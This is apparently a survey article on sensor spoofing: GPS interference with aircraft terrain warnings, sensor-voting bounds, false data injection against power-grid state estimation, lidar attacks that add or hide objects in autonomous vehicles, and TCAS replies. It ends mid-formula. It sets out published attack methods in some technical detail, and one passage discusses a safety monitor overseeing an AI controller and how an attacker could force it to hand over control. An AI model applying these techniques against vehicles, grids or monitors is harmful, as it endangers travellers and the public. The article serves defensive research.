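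EASA counted about 6,000 spoofing incidents in 2025, a quarter of them during approach. RNT Foundation's *(Here to stay) Spoofing* (2026) takes these figures from Aviation Week and also quotes a belief that the true number is 50 times higher, which would be 300,000 a year. Benoit Figuet, whose company tracks interference, told Hunt that interference affects around 900 flights a day, or roughly 330,000 a year. The two figures are close, but Figuet's includes jamming, so they don't confirm each other. *Air Travel Communications Threatened by Spoofing and Jamming Concerns* (2026), from GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, found in November that the FAA lacks tools to detect spoofing as it happens and can investigate only after someone reports it.

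### What crews should do about a warning they doubt

EASA advises crews to compare their position with ground-based radio beacons and the GPS time with other clocks, to follow the manufacturer's instructions, and to report anything odd to controllers. It also advises airlines to check that the backup systems work before an aircraft flies into an affected area. These checks help pilots recognise spoofing, but they still have to decide what to do when the warning sounds. Clausnitzer says they can either ignore it or carry out the mandatory manoeuvre, but cannot mute it or turn it down.

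A manager at a European airline told Quemener that crews must fly the manoeuvre the first time the alarm sounds and then analyse what happened. If it sounds again and the analysis found no danger, they turn it off and rely on the other systems. OpsGroup, an association of people who work in international flight operations, gave similar but narrower advice in its *Report of the 2024 GPS Spoofing Workgroup* (2024). It said crews should disable only the system's forward-looking function, to prevent false alerts at cruising height, and only if they have an approved procedure for it.

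In deciding whether to act on a terrain warning, pilots should give more weight to the phase of flight than to the number of alarms. Suppose that hitting a mountain is 10,000 times as bad as a needless climb. By the threshold derived earlier, pilots should climb whenever the chance that the warning is genuine exceeds about 1 in 10,000. For an aircraft cruising above every mountain in the region, the chance is practically zero. For one descending through cloud to an airport among hills, it could easily exceed 1 in 10,000, even if the crew has heard dozens of false warnings. An analysis that found no danger in cruise is therefore a poor reason to keep the alarm off for the landing.

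A needless climb can also take the aircraft into another's path. EASA notes that "Pull up" warnings have priority over traffic alerts, so a forged position could set off a false terrain warning that holds back a genuine warning about another aircraft. IATA also lists missing "Pull up" calls among the possible effects of interference, presumably because a false position can place the aircraft over flat ground when it is really near mountains. A crew that took the lack of a warning to mean there was no danger would then be wrong, and advice about doubtful alarms would not help because no alarm would sound.

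Spoofing also gradually erodes pilots' trust in their instruments. Ron Hay, president of the international pilots' federation, told Hunt that the false warnings were becoming normal and that he feared pilots would stop trusting critical safety systems. The OpsGroup workgroup named the degraded terrain warning system as its greatest safety concern. According to AIN's *OpsGroup Releases GPS Spoofing Workgroup Report* (2024), many workgroup members feared that spoofing could undo decades of work to stop crews from flying serviceable aircraft into the ground.

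The authorities are less alarmed. EASA does not consider the problem an "unsafe condition" that would justify mandatory action, though it has not ruled out acting later, and Hay himself calls it an operational headache that passengers need not worry about. IATA counted 1.32 accidents per million flights in 2025, down from 1.42 the year before, which supports their view so far. But crews need a genuine terrain warning so rarely that their trust in these warnings could decline for years before the accident rate reflected the change.

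GPS interference has contributed to one disaster. On 25 December 2024 an Azerbaijan Airlines flight from Baku to Grozny, in Russia, lost GPS near its destination, and its pilots reported "pull up" warnings. Their backup for GPS was ground beacons, but fog made it difficult to land using them. After two failed attempts they turned back, then lost the main flight controls and crashed in Kazakhstan. At least 38 of the 67 people on board died. Vladimir Putin said in October 2025 that Russian air defence missiles, fired at a Ukrainian drone, had exploded near the aircraft. Figuet does not regard GPS interference as the primary cause, but says it prevented the landing at Grozny. Ramsey Faragher of the Royal Institute of Navigation thinks the aircraft would very probably have landed an hour earlier without the interference.

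## Cross-checking sensors against each other, from 2009

A vehicle that navigates by GPS alone cannot recognise a well-forged signal, but one that also has an altimeter, motion sensors or a radio-beacon receiver can compare their readings. Engineers hope that an attacker will rarely control the input to every sensor, so the unaffected sensors will reveal the forgery. They have worked out fairly exactly when this cross-checking can succeed.

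### How many sensors a vote needs

Two sensors that measure the same thing can show that one of them is wrong, but not which one. The machine still has to do something when they disagree, and its rule for disagreements determines which attack is easier. If a car brakes only when both sensors report an obstacle, an attacker has to fool both to make it brake for nothing, but only one to keep it from braking for a real obstacle. If it brakes when either sensor reports an obstacle, the reverse is true.

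When two sensors disagree, a third can break the tie. In general, a machine needs at least 2f + 1 sensors measuring the same quantity to tolerate f that give false readings. With only 2f sensors, f could report the same false value while the other f reported the true one, and the machine could not determine from the readings which value was true. One more accurate sensor gives the true value a majority.

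Even working sensors rarely agree exactly, so Marzullo (1990) had each one report an interval that should contain the true value in *Tolerating Failures of Continuous-Valued Sensors*. If at most f of n sensors are wrong, the true value lies in at least n − f of the intervals. His algorithm returns the range from the smallest to the largest value that meets this condition. Rushby (2002) used proof-checking software in *Formal Verification of Marzullo's Sensor Fusion Interval* to confirm that this range always contains the true value. With at least 2f + 1 sensors, the range is also no wider than the widest interval that any sensor reported. But a faulty sensor might report a far too wide interval, so Marzullo requires more than 3f sensors to guard against that, which means at least four to tolerate one faulty sensor.

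A range that contains the true value can still lead to the wrong action. Marzullo gives the example of a relief valve that must open when the pressure in a vessel exceeds a limit. If the pressure is known only as a range, he would open the valve whenever any value in the range exceeds the limit, and accept that it will sometimes open needlessly.

A forger can exploit that choice. Suppose the limit is 105, one gauge reports 100–103 and a cruder one reports 99–106. If a third gauge agrees with the first, the combined range is 100–103 and the valve stays shut. If a forger makes the third gauge report 104–107, the combined range widens to 100–106 and the valve opens. Only one of the three readings is false, which is within the bound, and the range still contains the true pressure. The designer could prevent this by opening the valve only when the whole range exceeds the limit, but a forger could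 then use one false low reading to keep the valve shut in a real emergency.

### False data that passes the check

The control centre of a power grid can't simply take a vote, because most of its meters measure different things. It compares them through a model of the grid instead. Liu, Ning and Reiter (2009), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, found a blind spot in this method. The model is

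z = Hx + e,

where z is the list of meter readings, x the unknown state of the grid, e the small errors of the meters, and H a matrix that gives what each meter should read in any state. The layout of the grid and the electrical properties of its lines determine H. The control centre calculates the estimate x̂ that best fits the readings, then looks at the residual z − Hx̂, the part of the readings that the estimate fails to explain. If the residual is larger than a set threshold, the centre concludes that some readings are bad.

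Now let an attacker add a false amount a to the readings, and choose a = Hc for some list of numbers c. The best-fit estimate is x̂ = Kz, where K = (HᵀWH)⁻¹HᵀW and W gives more weight to the more accurate meters. Multiplying K by H gives the identity matrix, so the new estimate is

K(z + Hc) = x̂ + c,

and the new residual is

(z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂.

The false data shifts the estimate by c but leaves the residual unchanged, so a stricter threshold would not help detect it.

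For example, if three sensors measure the same quantity, H is a column of three ones and the estimate is the average of their readings.

| Attack | Readings | Estimate | Residuals |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.1, 9.9, 10.0 | 10.0 | 0.1, −0.1, 0.0 |
| Add 5 to the first sensor | 15.1, 9.9, 10.0 | 11.67 | 3.43, −1.77, −1.67 |
| Add 5 to all three | 15.1, 14.9, 15.0 | 15.0 | 0.1, −0.1, 0.0 |

The false data in the second row is obvious. In the third row, the estimate is further from the true value, yet the sensor readings agree as well as they did without an attack.

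This attacker had to corrupt every sensor, but an attacker on a power grid needs to corrupt only a small share of the meters. Each meter responds to only a few parts of the grid's state, so an attacker can fake a change in one part by altering only a few readings. In simulations of a standard test grid with 1,122 meters, Liu and colleagues could usually shift the estimate of one chosen part of the state by a chosen amount by corrupting just 10 meters.

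In a journal version with the same title, Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011) stressed that such an attacker has to know the grid's current configuration, which changes often and is normally available only to the control centres, and has to alter meters or their data, often at guarded substations. Experienced operators might also notice something odd. The 2009 result also relied on a simplified, linear model of the grid, but Xiao and Weng (2026), in *Limits of Residual-Based Detection for Physically Consistent False Data Injection*, showed in simulations that false readings can also pass the check in the full, nonlinear model if they obey the same physical laws as real ones.

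### Checking readings over time

The grid check uses readings from a single moment, but a machine can learn more from readings taken over time. For example, two position readings a second apart also reveal a car's speed. Engineers call a system observable if they can work out its full state from a series of sensor readings.

An attacker may control q of a machine's sensors and make them report anything, without the machine knowing which sensors they are. Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi (2012), in *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks*, proved that the machine can then recover the state only if any two possible states would produce different readings on more than 2q sensors. Shoukry and Tabuada (2013), in *Event-Triggered State Observers for Sparse Sensor Noise/Attacks*, stated the condition more intuitively, requiring that the system remain observable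 after any 2q sensors are removed.

To see why the number is 2q and not q, suppose that two states, X and Y, look different only to a certain 2q sensors. If the first q of these report X and the other q report Y, then either the state is X and the attacker controls the second group, or the state is Y and the attacker controls the first. The remaining sensors would read the same in both cases, so no amount of computing could determine which state is the real one.

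If all the sensors measure the same quantity, one is enough to observe it, so the condition requires at least 2q + 1 sensors, as in a vote. If they measure different things, the same number of sensors may tolerate fewer false ones. For example, a car might have three position sensors and two speed sensors. Its starting position can't be determined from speed alone, so at least one position sensor must remain after any 2q sensors are removed. The car can therefore tolerate only one false sensor, rather than the two that five identical sensors could tolerate. Similarly, if only 10 meters on a power grid respond to a change, an attacker who controls all 10 can fake that change without being detected. An attacker who controls five would trigger an alarm, but the control centre couldn't tell which five to believe.

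Fawzi and colleagues also proved that almost all systems, in a mathematical sense, can tolerate any number of compromised sensors below half. The result is weaker in practice, because a system can pass the test by a margin smaller than ordinary measurement noise. In *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack*, Al-Eryani (2026) found that an error of a fraction of a per cent in the model could change the calculated number of tolerable compromised sensors threefold.

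Al-Eryani applied the condition to an authority rule in mobile phone networks, where a safety monitor watches an AI controller and hands control to a simpler, verified program when the network approaches an unsafe state. The monitor only has to determine whether the state is safe, not the full state. On a model network, this weaker requirement raised the number of corrupt channels the monitor could tolerate from one to two if the danger was an outage in one cell, and to three if it was excessive total load. Trusted channels helped more, with three counters that outsiders could not influence raising the number from two to six, because the monitor could determine the state from those counters alone, even if every other channel was corrupt.

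Al-Eryani's best monitor hands over control if any state consistent with the readings is unsafe. Like Marzullo's valve, it doesn't miss a real danger, but an attacker who can push the network close to the boundary can still make it hand over control.

### Sensors that fail together

These bounds are based on the number of sensors giving false readings, which is a good measure of an attacker's effort only if each sensor must be fooled separately. Marzullo's method likewise requires sensors that "fail independently". If three sensors are each wrong for one hour in 1,000, and their errors are independent, two or more will be wrong together for about three hours in a million. A shared fault that affects two of them for one hour in 10,000 adds 100 hours in a million, so it will cause almost all the wrong votes.

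A forger can look for a source of error that several sensors share. Suppose seven instruments vote on a vehicle's position, which should be enough to tolerate three false readings. If four of them rely on GPS, one forged signal produces four false readings, which is a majority. Those four instruments should therefore count as one when calculating how many false readings the vote can tolerate. An AI agent that checks a claim against an official record has the same weakness if whoever made the claim can also write to the record.

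A vote among sensors can fail when the same cause affects most of them, as it did in two cases involving Airbus aircraft. The aircraft have three sensors that measure the angle at which the wing meets the air, and an automatic protection that lowers the nose if the angle becomes dangerously steep. In one case, on 5 November 2014, two of the sensors on a Lufthansa A321 climbing out of Bilbao stuck at 4.2° and 4.6° within about a minute of each other, according to Aviation Safety Network's *Serious incident Airbus A321-231 D-AIDP, Wednesday 5 November 2014*. AeroInside's *Lufthansa A321 near Bilbao on Nov 5th 2014* reports that the system disregarded the third sensor because its reading differed from the other two. The protection then acted on the stuck readings, and the aircraft lost 4,000 feet before the crew regained control.

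In the other case, in 2008, workers rinsed an A320 three days before a flight near Perpignan, France, and water entered two of its sensors. The water froze during the flight and jammed both sensors, according to the Flight Safety Foundation. The protection failed to act when the crew tested it, and the aircraft crashed. Three sensors are enough to outvote one faulty sensor, but not two that have jammed.

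Some systems also give one sensor far more influence than the others. Navigation software often weights each sensor by the inverse square of its expected error, so if there are two sensors and one is ten times as precise, it gets about 99% of the weight. *SoK* (2025), a review of attacks on sensors, describes cases in which readings from a vehicle's lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses) and motion sensors became so uncertain that GPS dominated the result. An attacker could then take over the combined estimate by spoofing GPS alone.

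### Overlap measured on real roads

Recordings of real traffic show that cameras and lidar do not fail independently. In *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*, Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026) ran one detection program on the camera images and another on the lidar data, and checked which of 187,544 labelled objects each program found. The table's column for independent misses gives the product of the camera and lidar miss rates.

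| Distance | Camera misses | Lidar misses | Both miss, if independent | Both miss, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 10 m | 18.7% | 15.6% | 2.9% | 5.2% |
| 10–30 m | 42.5% | 31.0% | 13.2% | 19.7% |
| 30–50 m | 62.1% | 42.9% | 26.6% | 35.2% |
| Over 50 m | 77.1% | 62.1% | 47.9% | 58.3% |
| All | 53.6% | 39.8% | 21.3% | 31.2% |

Within 10 metres, where a miss matters most, both programs missed the same object nearly twice as often as they would if their misses were independent. Much of this overlap probably arises because some objects are small or partly hidden, which makes them hard for any sensor to detect. The rates also depend on the programs, and better ones would miss fewer objects. Equipment faults could add to the overlap, but Possenti, Cianca and colleagues (2026), in *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles*, found no earlier work that systematically catalogued how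 different faults interact when they occur together.

In the recordings, at least one program found 94.8% of the objects within 10 metres, but only 70.9% were found by both. A car that reacted only when both agreed would therefore be harder to trick into braking, but would ignore many more real objects. It could also still be fooled by forged evidence. In *Cross-Modal Phantom*, Khan and Hasan (2026) fooled a combined system in 85.5% of simulated attacks by adding matching false objects to both channels.

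### One clock for many meters

Sensors on a power grid have a less obvious shared source of error in their clocks. Phasor measurement units record how far the alternating voltage is through its cycle, called its phase, at many places at once. Comparing these phases requires clocks that agree to within microseconds. Most units get their time from satellites, and the industry group NASPI (2020) told the US standards agency NIST that losing GPS would affect most of those in use.

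A forged time signal shifts the measured phase by

360° × frequency × clock error.

On a 60 Hz grid, a clock error of one millisecond shifts the measured phase angle by 21.6°. Every measurement that relies on the same clock shifts by the same angle, so comparing those measurements with one another does not reveal the error. Comparing them with measurements from the rest of the grid may not reveal it either. *Security Measures for Grids against Rank-1 Undetectable Time-Synchronization Attacks* (2020) describes earlier work that found combinations of clock errors that change the estimated state of the grid without setting off the check for bad data. These are timing versions of the attack that Liu and colleagues found.

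When an operator reconnects a part of the grid that has been running separately, the two sides must be in phase, because closing the breaker at the wrong moment can cause a damaging surge. *An Inspection Game for Monitor Design Against GNSS Timing Attacks* (2026) finds that, without a model of normal operation, neither of two phasor units in this situation can distinguish a tampered clock from certain physical disturbances. Operators therefore periodically check the clocks against an independent time source, and the study calculates how long they can safely wait between checks.

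A shared clock can also cause problems without an attacker. The American grid operator PJM (2025) presented lessons from an incident in which a failed GPS clock led to a loss of grid monitoring and control. One lesson was to test which systems depend on the same time source, so that engineers can remove single points of failure.

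## False and missing objects in lidar and cameras, from 2015

Lidar also depends on accurate timing. It sends out a pulse of laser light, waits for the echo and calculates the distance d to the object that reflected it:

d = c × t / 2,

where c is the speed of light and t the time between sending the pulse and receiving the echo. The division by two allows for the journey out and back. Repeating the measurement in many directions produces a point cloud, a three-dimensional picture made of separate points, in which detection software looks for cars and pedestrians.

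Hu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Spoofing Detection for LiDAR in Autonomous Vehicles*, trace the weakness of lidar to receivers that accept light without checking where it came from. An outside laser of the right wavelength can therefore supply a false echo. An echo that arrives 100 nanoseconds before the real one makes the object appear 15 metres closer. The laser can also hide an object, either by moving the object's points elsewhere or by flooding the receiver with pulses until the lidar misses the genuine echo. These attacks can make a vehicle brake automatically for a false object on the road or fail to brake for a pedestrian.

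To make a false object appear closer than the spoofer's own position, a spoofer must predict the lidar's next pulse, because sending each pulse back as it arrives would be too late. Suppose the spoofer is 50 metres from the car and wants an obstacle to appear at 20 metres. The false echo has to reach the lidar 133 nanoseconds after the lidar fires, but light takes 167 nanoseconds to cover 50 metres, so the spoofer must fire about 33 nanoseconds before the lidar does.

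### From false points to false cars

Jonathan Petit and colleagues demonstrated the first attack in 2015 by relaying a lidar's own pulses back to it. *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen* (Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues, 2023) reports that this added at least 200 points, but only directly behind the spoofer, as seen from the lidar. A car would have reached the attacker's equipment before the false object. Robohub's *Tricking LIDAR and robocars* noted that some lidars report several echoes for each pulse, which would probably reveal the extra one. In 2017 another team predicted the lidar's scan and placed points closer to the car, but only about ten.

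To make a false car appear, an attacker must inject lidar points that the detection software recognises as a car. *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2019) describes an attempt to fool Apollo, the driving software of the Chinese company Baidu, by replaying false points from earlier attacks. Apollo reported no obstacle. The researchers then searched for patterns that would exploit weaknesses in Apollo's neural network, and found that about 60 points could make it detect a false obstacle. However, they had spoofed the lidar only indoors, and tested the effect on the road by adding points to recordings of real streets.

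That attack required detailed knowledge of the network, but *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2020) presented one that did not and that succeeded 80% of the time on average across the detection programs it targeted. The paper also proposed a redesigned detector that cut the success rate to 2.3%. Other software defences check whether the scene is physically plausible. A real car blocks the view behind it, so a detected "car" with many points visible through it is probably false. Hu and colleagues object that a spoofer who arranges the points convincingly enough will pass any such check.

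Attackers can fool cameras without a laser. In 2020 Ben Nassi and colleagues projected flat images of pedestrians and road signs in front of cars with driver assistance. A Tesla slowed down for a projected pedestrian, and a Mobileye warning unit registered false speed limits. Some images worked even when shown for a fraction of a second, so an attacker could hide one in a digital billboard advertisement. The researchers proposed software that checks an object's brightness, surface, depth and surroundings for signs that it is only a picture.

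### Newer lidars resist false shapes but not removal

Most early lidar attacks targeted the Velodyne VLP-16. Sato and colleagues tested nine lidar models from two generations, along with three types of detection software. Using better equipment, they added more than 6,000 points to the VLP-16's picture, enough to draw a recognisable car or person without exploiting any weakness in the software. But the VLP-16 was the only one of the nine on which an attacker could reliably produce a chosen shape.

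Many newer lidars randomly vary the timing of their pulses. Some also use pulse fingerprinting, in which the lidar sends pulses in pairs, varies the interval between them and accepts only echoes with the matching interval. Manufacturers introduced both features to stop nearby lidars from interfering with one another, but the features also defeat a spoofer who has to predict the next pulse.

Hiding an object requires no such prediction. Sato and colleagues flooded the receiver with rapid pulses, which replaced the real distances with random ones. They could remove more than 5,000 points from an area 10 metres square, enough to hide five cars. Random timing did not prevent this, but the attack succeeded only about 2% of the time against lidars that used fingerprinting.

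Newer lidars are a counterexample to Patell and Guest's suggestion that, with physical sensors, absence may be harder to forge than presence. These lidars report only one or a few echoes for each pulse, so an attacker can replace the real echo with a stronger false one instead of having to cancel it. But a convincing false car needs hundreds of echoes at the right times.

### Hiding a pedestrian from a moving car

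Until 2025, nobody had shown that these attacks worked on a car at normal road speeds. Earlier tests had reached at most 5 km/h, from no more than 15 metres away. Sato, Suzuki and colleagues, in *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, built a roadside system that could follow a car at 60 km/h from 110 metres away.

The system first has to find the lidar on the approaching car. A program that searched ordinary camera images for it succeeded at 5 metres but failed at 10. The team therefore used an infrared camera, which picks up the light that a lidar must emit to work. At 20 metres, the camera found three lidar models at least 90% of the time. Tracking software compared successive frames to filter out stray reflections, and a motor turned the laser to follow the car. An aiming error of one degree puts the beam 1.7 metres off target at 100 metres, so the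 team widened the beam to cover about 100 times the area of earlier ones.

The researchers also found a way around fingerprinting. If false pulses arrive quickly enough, some pair of them will have the right interval by chance. The team estimates the probability of success as

min(1, T_α / T_A),

where T_α is the error in the interval that the lidar tolerates and T_A is the time between false pulses. If the pulses are ten times further apart than the tolerance, about one attempt in ten succeeds. A laser that fires too fast overheats and loses power, so the spoofer fires at the highest rate only while the lidar is scanning the object that the attacker wants to hide. With everything stationary, this removed 96% and 100% of the points in the target area from two fingerprinted models. Outdoors, it hid a car 12 metres away from Apollo's detector 98% of the time over 15 seconds.

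The team ran the moving tests on a rented private road. A person drove the car towards a pedestrian standing two metres to the side of the lane, with the spoofer ten metres from the pedestrian. The team made four runs at each of six speeds from 10 to 60 km/h, and speed made little difference to the results. The table shows how often the detection software missed the pedestrian, using the 60 km/h runs for the attack figures. Unlike the Livox Horizon, the Hesai AT128 has fingerprinting.

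| Distance to pedestrian | Livox, no attack | Livox, attack | Hesai, no attack | Hesai, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60–70 m | 24% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| 50–60 m | 6% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| 40–50 m | 11% | 100% | 30% | 100% |
| 30–40 m | 0% | 100% | 47% | 87% |
| 20–30 m | 0% | 96% | 51% | 50% |
| 10–20 m | 0% | 85% | 50% | 72% |
| Under 10 m | 50% | 85% | 68% | 27% |

The study's headline success rate, at least 96% until the car is 20 metres away, was measured on the Livox. That distance matters because a car at 60 km/h needs about 20 metres to brake, not counting reaction time. Against the fingerprinted Hesai, the attack worked every time beyond 40 metres but had no visible effect at 20–30 metres, where the software missed the pedestrian half the time even without the attack. Sato and colleagues blame the decline mainly on their receiver, which sometimes failed to detect the lidar's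 light and so did not start the attack. They expect a better receiver, or software that predicts the timing from earlier scans, to fix this.

A car may still brake even if an attack has a high success rate per scan. At 60 km/h a car covers ten metres in 0.6 seconds, during which a typical lidar might make six scans. If an attack hides a pedestrian in 87% of scans, and each scan is independent, the chance of hiding the pedestrian in all six is 43%. At 50% per scan, it is less than 2%. These figures are only a rough guide, because failures probably cluster and the car may need several detections before it brakes. But an attacker who wants to suppress braking has to keep succeeding, whereas a false obstacle may cause hard braking within a few scans. In a separate test at 60 km/h, the team placed a false wall in front of an older lidar with a predictable scan. The wall contained about 1,000 points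 when the car was 20–30 metres away.

### The effect on driving software

Sato and colleagues also attacked a small autonomous vehicle controlled by Autoware, a widely used open-source driving program. Without an attack, the vehicle stopped seven metres short of an inflatable dummy car. When the researchers removed the dummy's lidar points, the vehicle drove into the dummy. When they instead created a false wall, the vehicle stopped and stayed there for as long as the attack lasted. The first attack suppressed the trigger for stopping and the second created a false one, both in a real vehicle, although not at dangerous speeds. The vehicle travelled at up to 5 km/h in the removal test and 15 km/h in the false-wall test because the site did not allow more.

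The vehicle also used an older lidar without fingerprinting. The study therefore tested high speed, fingerprinting and autonomous control, but never all three at once. The researchers think a crash at higher speed is very likely feasible. Their results make that plausible for a vehicle that relies on a lidar like the Livox, but they are weaker evidence that it could happen to a vehicle with a fingerprinted lidar and several other sensors.

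The researchers suggest detecting the attack by the random pattern it leaves in the point cloud, for instance by measuring the pattern's entropy, or disorder. *From Lab to Road* (Suzuki, Sato and colleagues, 2025), a journal version, added a detection method. Nonaka, Matsuno and colleagues (2026) write in *A Secure dToF LiDAR SoC with Dual-Domain Fingerprinting and Event-Driven AFE Circuit* that this method looks for the attack's characteristic frequencies in the lidar's raw timing data. They note that such a detector can raise an alarm but cannot restore the missing pedestrian.

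The car still needs a rule for what to do after the alarm. Sato and colleagues call this an open problem but think that slowing down would help, as it does for human drivers who can't see well. That rule would create a new false trigger, because anyone able to flood the lidar could slow the car at will. This risk would usually be acceptable, since slowing unnecessarily is much less dangerous than failing to detect a pedestrian. On a motorway with a truck close behind, the car would have to slow gently.

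### How realistic the threat is

Sceptics have good reasons to doubt that these attacks will work outside a test site. *Anywhere, Any-Stymie* (2026) argues that spoofing is hard to sustain against moving vehicles because it needs precise aiming, close synchronisation and continuous contact with the sensor. The 2025 tests weaken part of this objection, because flooding a lidar without pulse fingerprinting requires no synchronisation and the attack system kept its aim at 60 km/h. But the road was straight and flat, and the researchers knew the lidar's height in advance. Sato and colleagues estimate that the device costs about $2,300 and the supporting equipment another $10,000, and that the attack also requires considerable engineering work.

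Commercial vehicles may also behave differently from research software. Another team at the same 2025 conference tested attacks on commercial systems that recognise traffic signs. According to Security Boulevard's *On the realism of LiDAR spoofing attacks against autonomous driving vehicle*, some attacks that had worked in academic studies succeeded every time against one particular function, but the results did not carry over to commercial systems in general. One reason was that the commercial systems store a sign's location once they have recognised it, so an attacker who wants to hide a sign has to do so from the first moment it could be recognised.

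A driverless taxi also has more sensors than the test vehicle. The latest system from the American robotaxi company Waymo has 13 cameras, four lidars and six radars with overlapping views, according to SlashGear's *What Are Those Spinning Domes On Top Of Waymo Cars For?*. The extra lidars may help less than their number suggests, because Sato and colleagues say that lidars interfere with one another when they scan the same area, so probably only one covers each area. Cameras and radars are a better safeguard, but outsiders can't tell how much weight a commercial car gives them when they conflict with the lidar.

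No confirmed attack of this kind on a public road was publicly known by early December 2026. Waymo's cars alone had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June, so such attacks have evidently not been common. An attack might be hard to recognise, though, because the laser light is invisible and successfully removing a pedestrian from the lidar data could look like an ordinary detection failure. Investigators would have the best chance of telling the two apart if the car had saved its point clouds, because flooding leaves an unusual pattern in them.

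Before publishing, the researchers informed five lidar suppliers and eight companies that develop autonomous vehicles, and one car manufacturer asked for more time to investigate. American politicians have worried more about the suppliers. Cadena 3's *Un laboratorio del gobierno de EE.UU. investiga el lidar chino* describes a US government laboratory's review of whether Chinese lidars pose a security risk, for example by letting someone disable many of them at once. A manufacturer that could do this would control the sensor itself, so checking the incoming light would not help.

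### Authenticating the light

Randomised timing and pulse fingerprinting authenticate a lidar's echoes only weakly. A longer code would be harder to match by chance, but it would require more pulses. Doubling the number of pulses would double the laser's average power, which could harm people's eyes. Weakening each pulse instead would shorten the lidar's range.

Nonaka and colleagues avoid adding pulses by varying the relative strength of the two that a fingerprinted lidar already sends. Their chip is designed to accept a pair only if

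|Δt̂ − Δt| ≤ τ and |r̂ − r| ≤ ε,

where Δt is the interval between the pulses as sent and r the ratio of their strengths. The hats mark the received values, and τ and ε are the permitted errors. Hu and colleagues had criticised the use of signal strength for authentication, because the material and roughness of an object affect how much light it reflects. The ratio largely avoids this problem, since the same object weakens both pulses by the same proportion.

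In an indoor test with a pedestrian 40 metres away, flooding ruined every measurement without the new check, but 73% survived with it. That result is preliminary because the researchers scanned the scene twice at different laser strengths and applied the check to the data afterwards. The chip has not yet authenticated pulse pairs as they arrive. The researchers also did not test an attacker who relays the lidar's own pulses, which would preserve both the interval and the ratio.

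Hu and colleagues propose checking the Doppler shift, the change in the frequency of light when its source and receiver move relative to each other. When a car drives towards a stationary object, the frequency of its lidar's light rises on the way out and again on the way back. Light that comes directly from a stationary attacker's laser is shifted only once. At 60 km/h, with a common lidar wavelength of 905 nanometres, the shifts are about 37 and 18 megahertz. The difference is only about one part in 18 million of the light's frequency, but they report that they could measure Doppler shifts with only minor changes to a lidar.

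This method tests each point separately, so arranging the points in a convincing shape does not help the attacker. However, the difference disappears when the car is stationary. An attacker who can control both speed and laser frequency could also try to imitate the expected shift. Hu and colleagues also analyse this case, and use a statistical test to allow for small, unpredictable changes in the car's speed. Lidar that sends a continuous beam of varying frequency resists outside light better than pulsed lidar, but Nonaka and colleagues consider it too complex and expensive for many cars.

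It may also be possible to recover the real echoes after an attack. *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* (Yoshida, Sato and colleagues, 2026) does this using the full record of incoming light, which a lidar normally discards after picking out the strongest peak. Many lidars measure several directions at once. The attacker's beam is too wide to hit only one receiver, so all of them record the same false pulses. Genuine echoes differ by direction, so agreement between receivers is a sign of forgery.

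Deleting every signal the receivers had in common left some false pulses behind and removed too many real echoes, so the team trained a neural network on simulated attacks to tell the two apart. In real tests, it recovered 92% of hidden vehicles when the lidar was stationary and 73% when it was moving. The network needs data that most lidars do not save.

All these checks test for light from an outside source, but an attacker can also mislead a lidar with the lidar's own light. *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025) used mirrors to create false obstacles and hide real ones, both of which could disrupt Autoware. A mirror returns genuine pulses along a misleading path, so their intervals and relative strengths should still match. *PhantomLiDAR* (2025) manipulated the lidar's internal circuits with electromagnetic interference instead of light.

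### Comparing lidar with other sensors

Some vehicles also use lidar to determine their own position, by matching each scan to previous ones. Nagata, Koide and colleagues (2026) showed in *D-SLAMSpoof* that false points can make this estimated position drift, even in cities, which have many real landmarks. They also found that motion sensors, which do not depend on outside signals, could reveal the attack and reduce the drift.

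A camera is the natural sensor to pair with lidar for detecting obstacles. Two cameras with overlapping views can estimate distance and might notice that the lidar has missed a pedestrian. But *SoK* describes how removing an object from the lidar data can still lead to a collision if the software gives lidar the most weight. Cameras can also be attacked with projected phantoms, lasers or, if a language model helps to drive the car, printed signs. Solanki, Amiri and colleagues (2026), in *Blinded by the Beam*, propose a real-time defence against lasers that create misleading patterns in camera images. In simulation, Khan and Hasan fooled a combined system with matching false objects, which shows why each sensor needs its own protection. The attack would be harder on the road, because the attacker would have to keep both forgeries aligned as the car moved.

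In the recordings of real traffic described earlier, camera and lidar programs often disagreed without any attack, so a car that treated every mismatch as an attack would stop constantly. Spencer Hallyburton, who studies attacks on combined sensors, said in Inside Autonomous Vehicles' *Cyber attacks can fool LiDAR on autonomous vehicles* that no software had yet been sufficiently validated to decide whether lidar and stereo cameras agree, or what the car should do if they don't.

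## False collision warnings in airliners, from 2019

When the Traffic alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) issues an instruction to climb or descend, airline pilots must follow it at once, even if an air traffic controller has just told them to do the opposite. TCAS bases these instructions on radio replies that carry no proof of who sent them.

### An order that outranks the controller

TCAS tracks nearby aircraft without help from the ground and gives two kinds of alert. A traffic advisory warns the crew that another aircraft could become a threat. A resolution advisory is an order to climb, descend or level off. When two equipped aircraft threaten each other, their systems exchange messages so that they don't send both aircraft in the same direction.

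The rule that pilots follow TCAS orders became strict after two aircraft collided near Überlingen, Germany, in July 2002. TCAS ordered one crew to descend, and they did. It ordered the other crew to climb, but they obeyed a controller who had told them to descend. The aircraft would have passed safely if both crews had followed TCAS, according to *Understanding Realistic Attacks on Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems* (Smith, Strohmeier and colleagues, 2020). Pilots now have to follow a TCAS order unless doing so would endanger the aircraft, and must never manoeuvre in the opposite direction. The International Civil Aviation Organization expects them to respond within five seconds. Controllers have to let the aircraft manoeuvre until the pilots report that the conflict is over.

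Five seconds gives a pilot enough time to react to a warning but hardly enough to investigate it. Some aircraft fly the avoidance manoeuvre automatically, without any action by the pilot.

### How a false reply creates an aircraft

TCAS sends out radio queries, and nearby aircraft answer them automatically with a device called a transponder. The reply contains the aircraft's altitude. TCAS estimates the direction from the angle at which the reply arrives, with an error of up to 27 degrees, and calculates the range from the reply time, much as a lidar does from its echoes:

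range = ½ × c × (ΔT − 3 µs),

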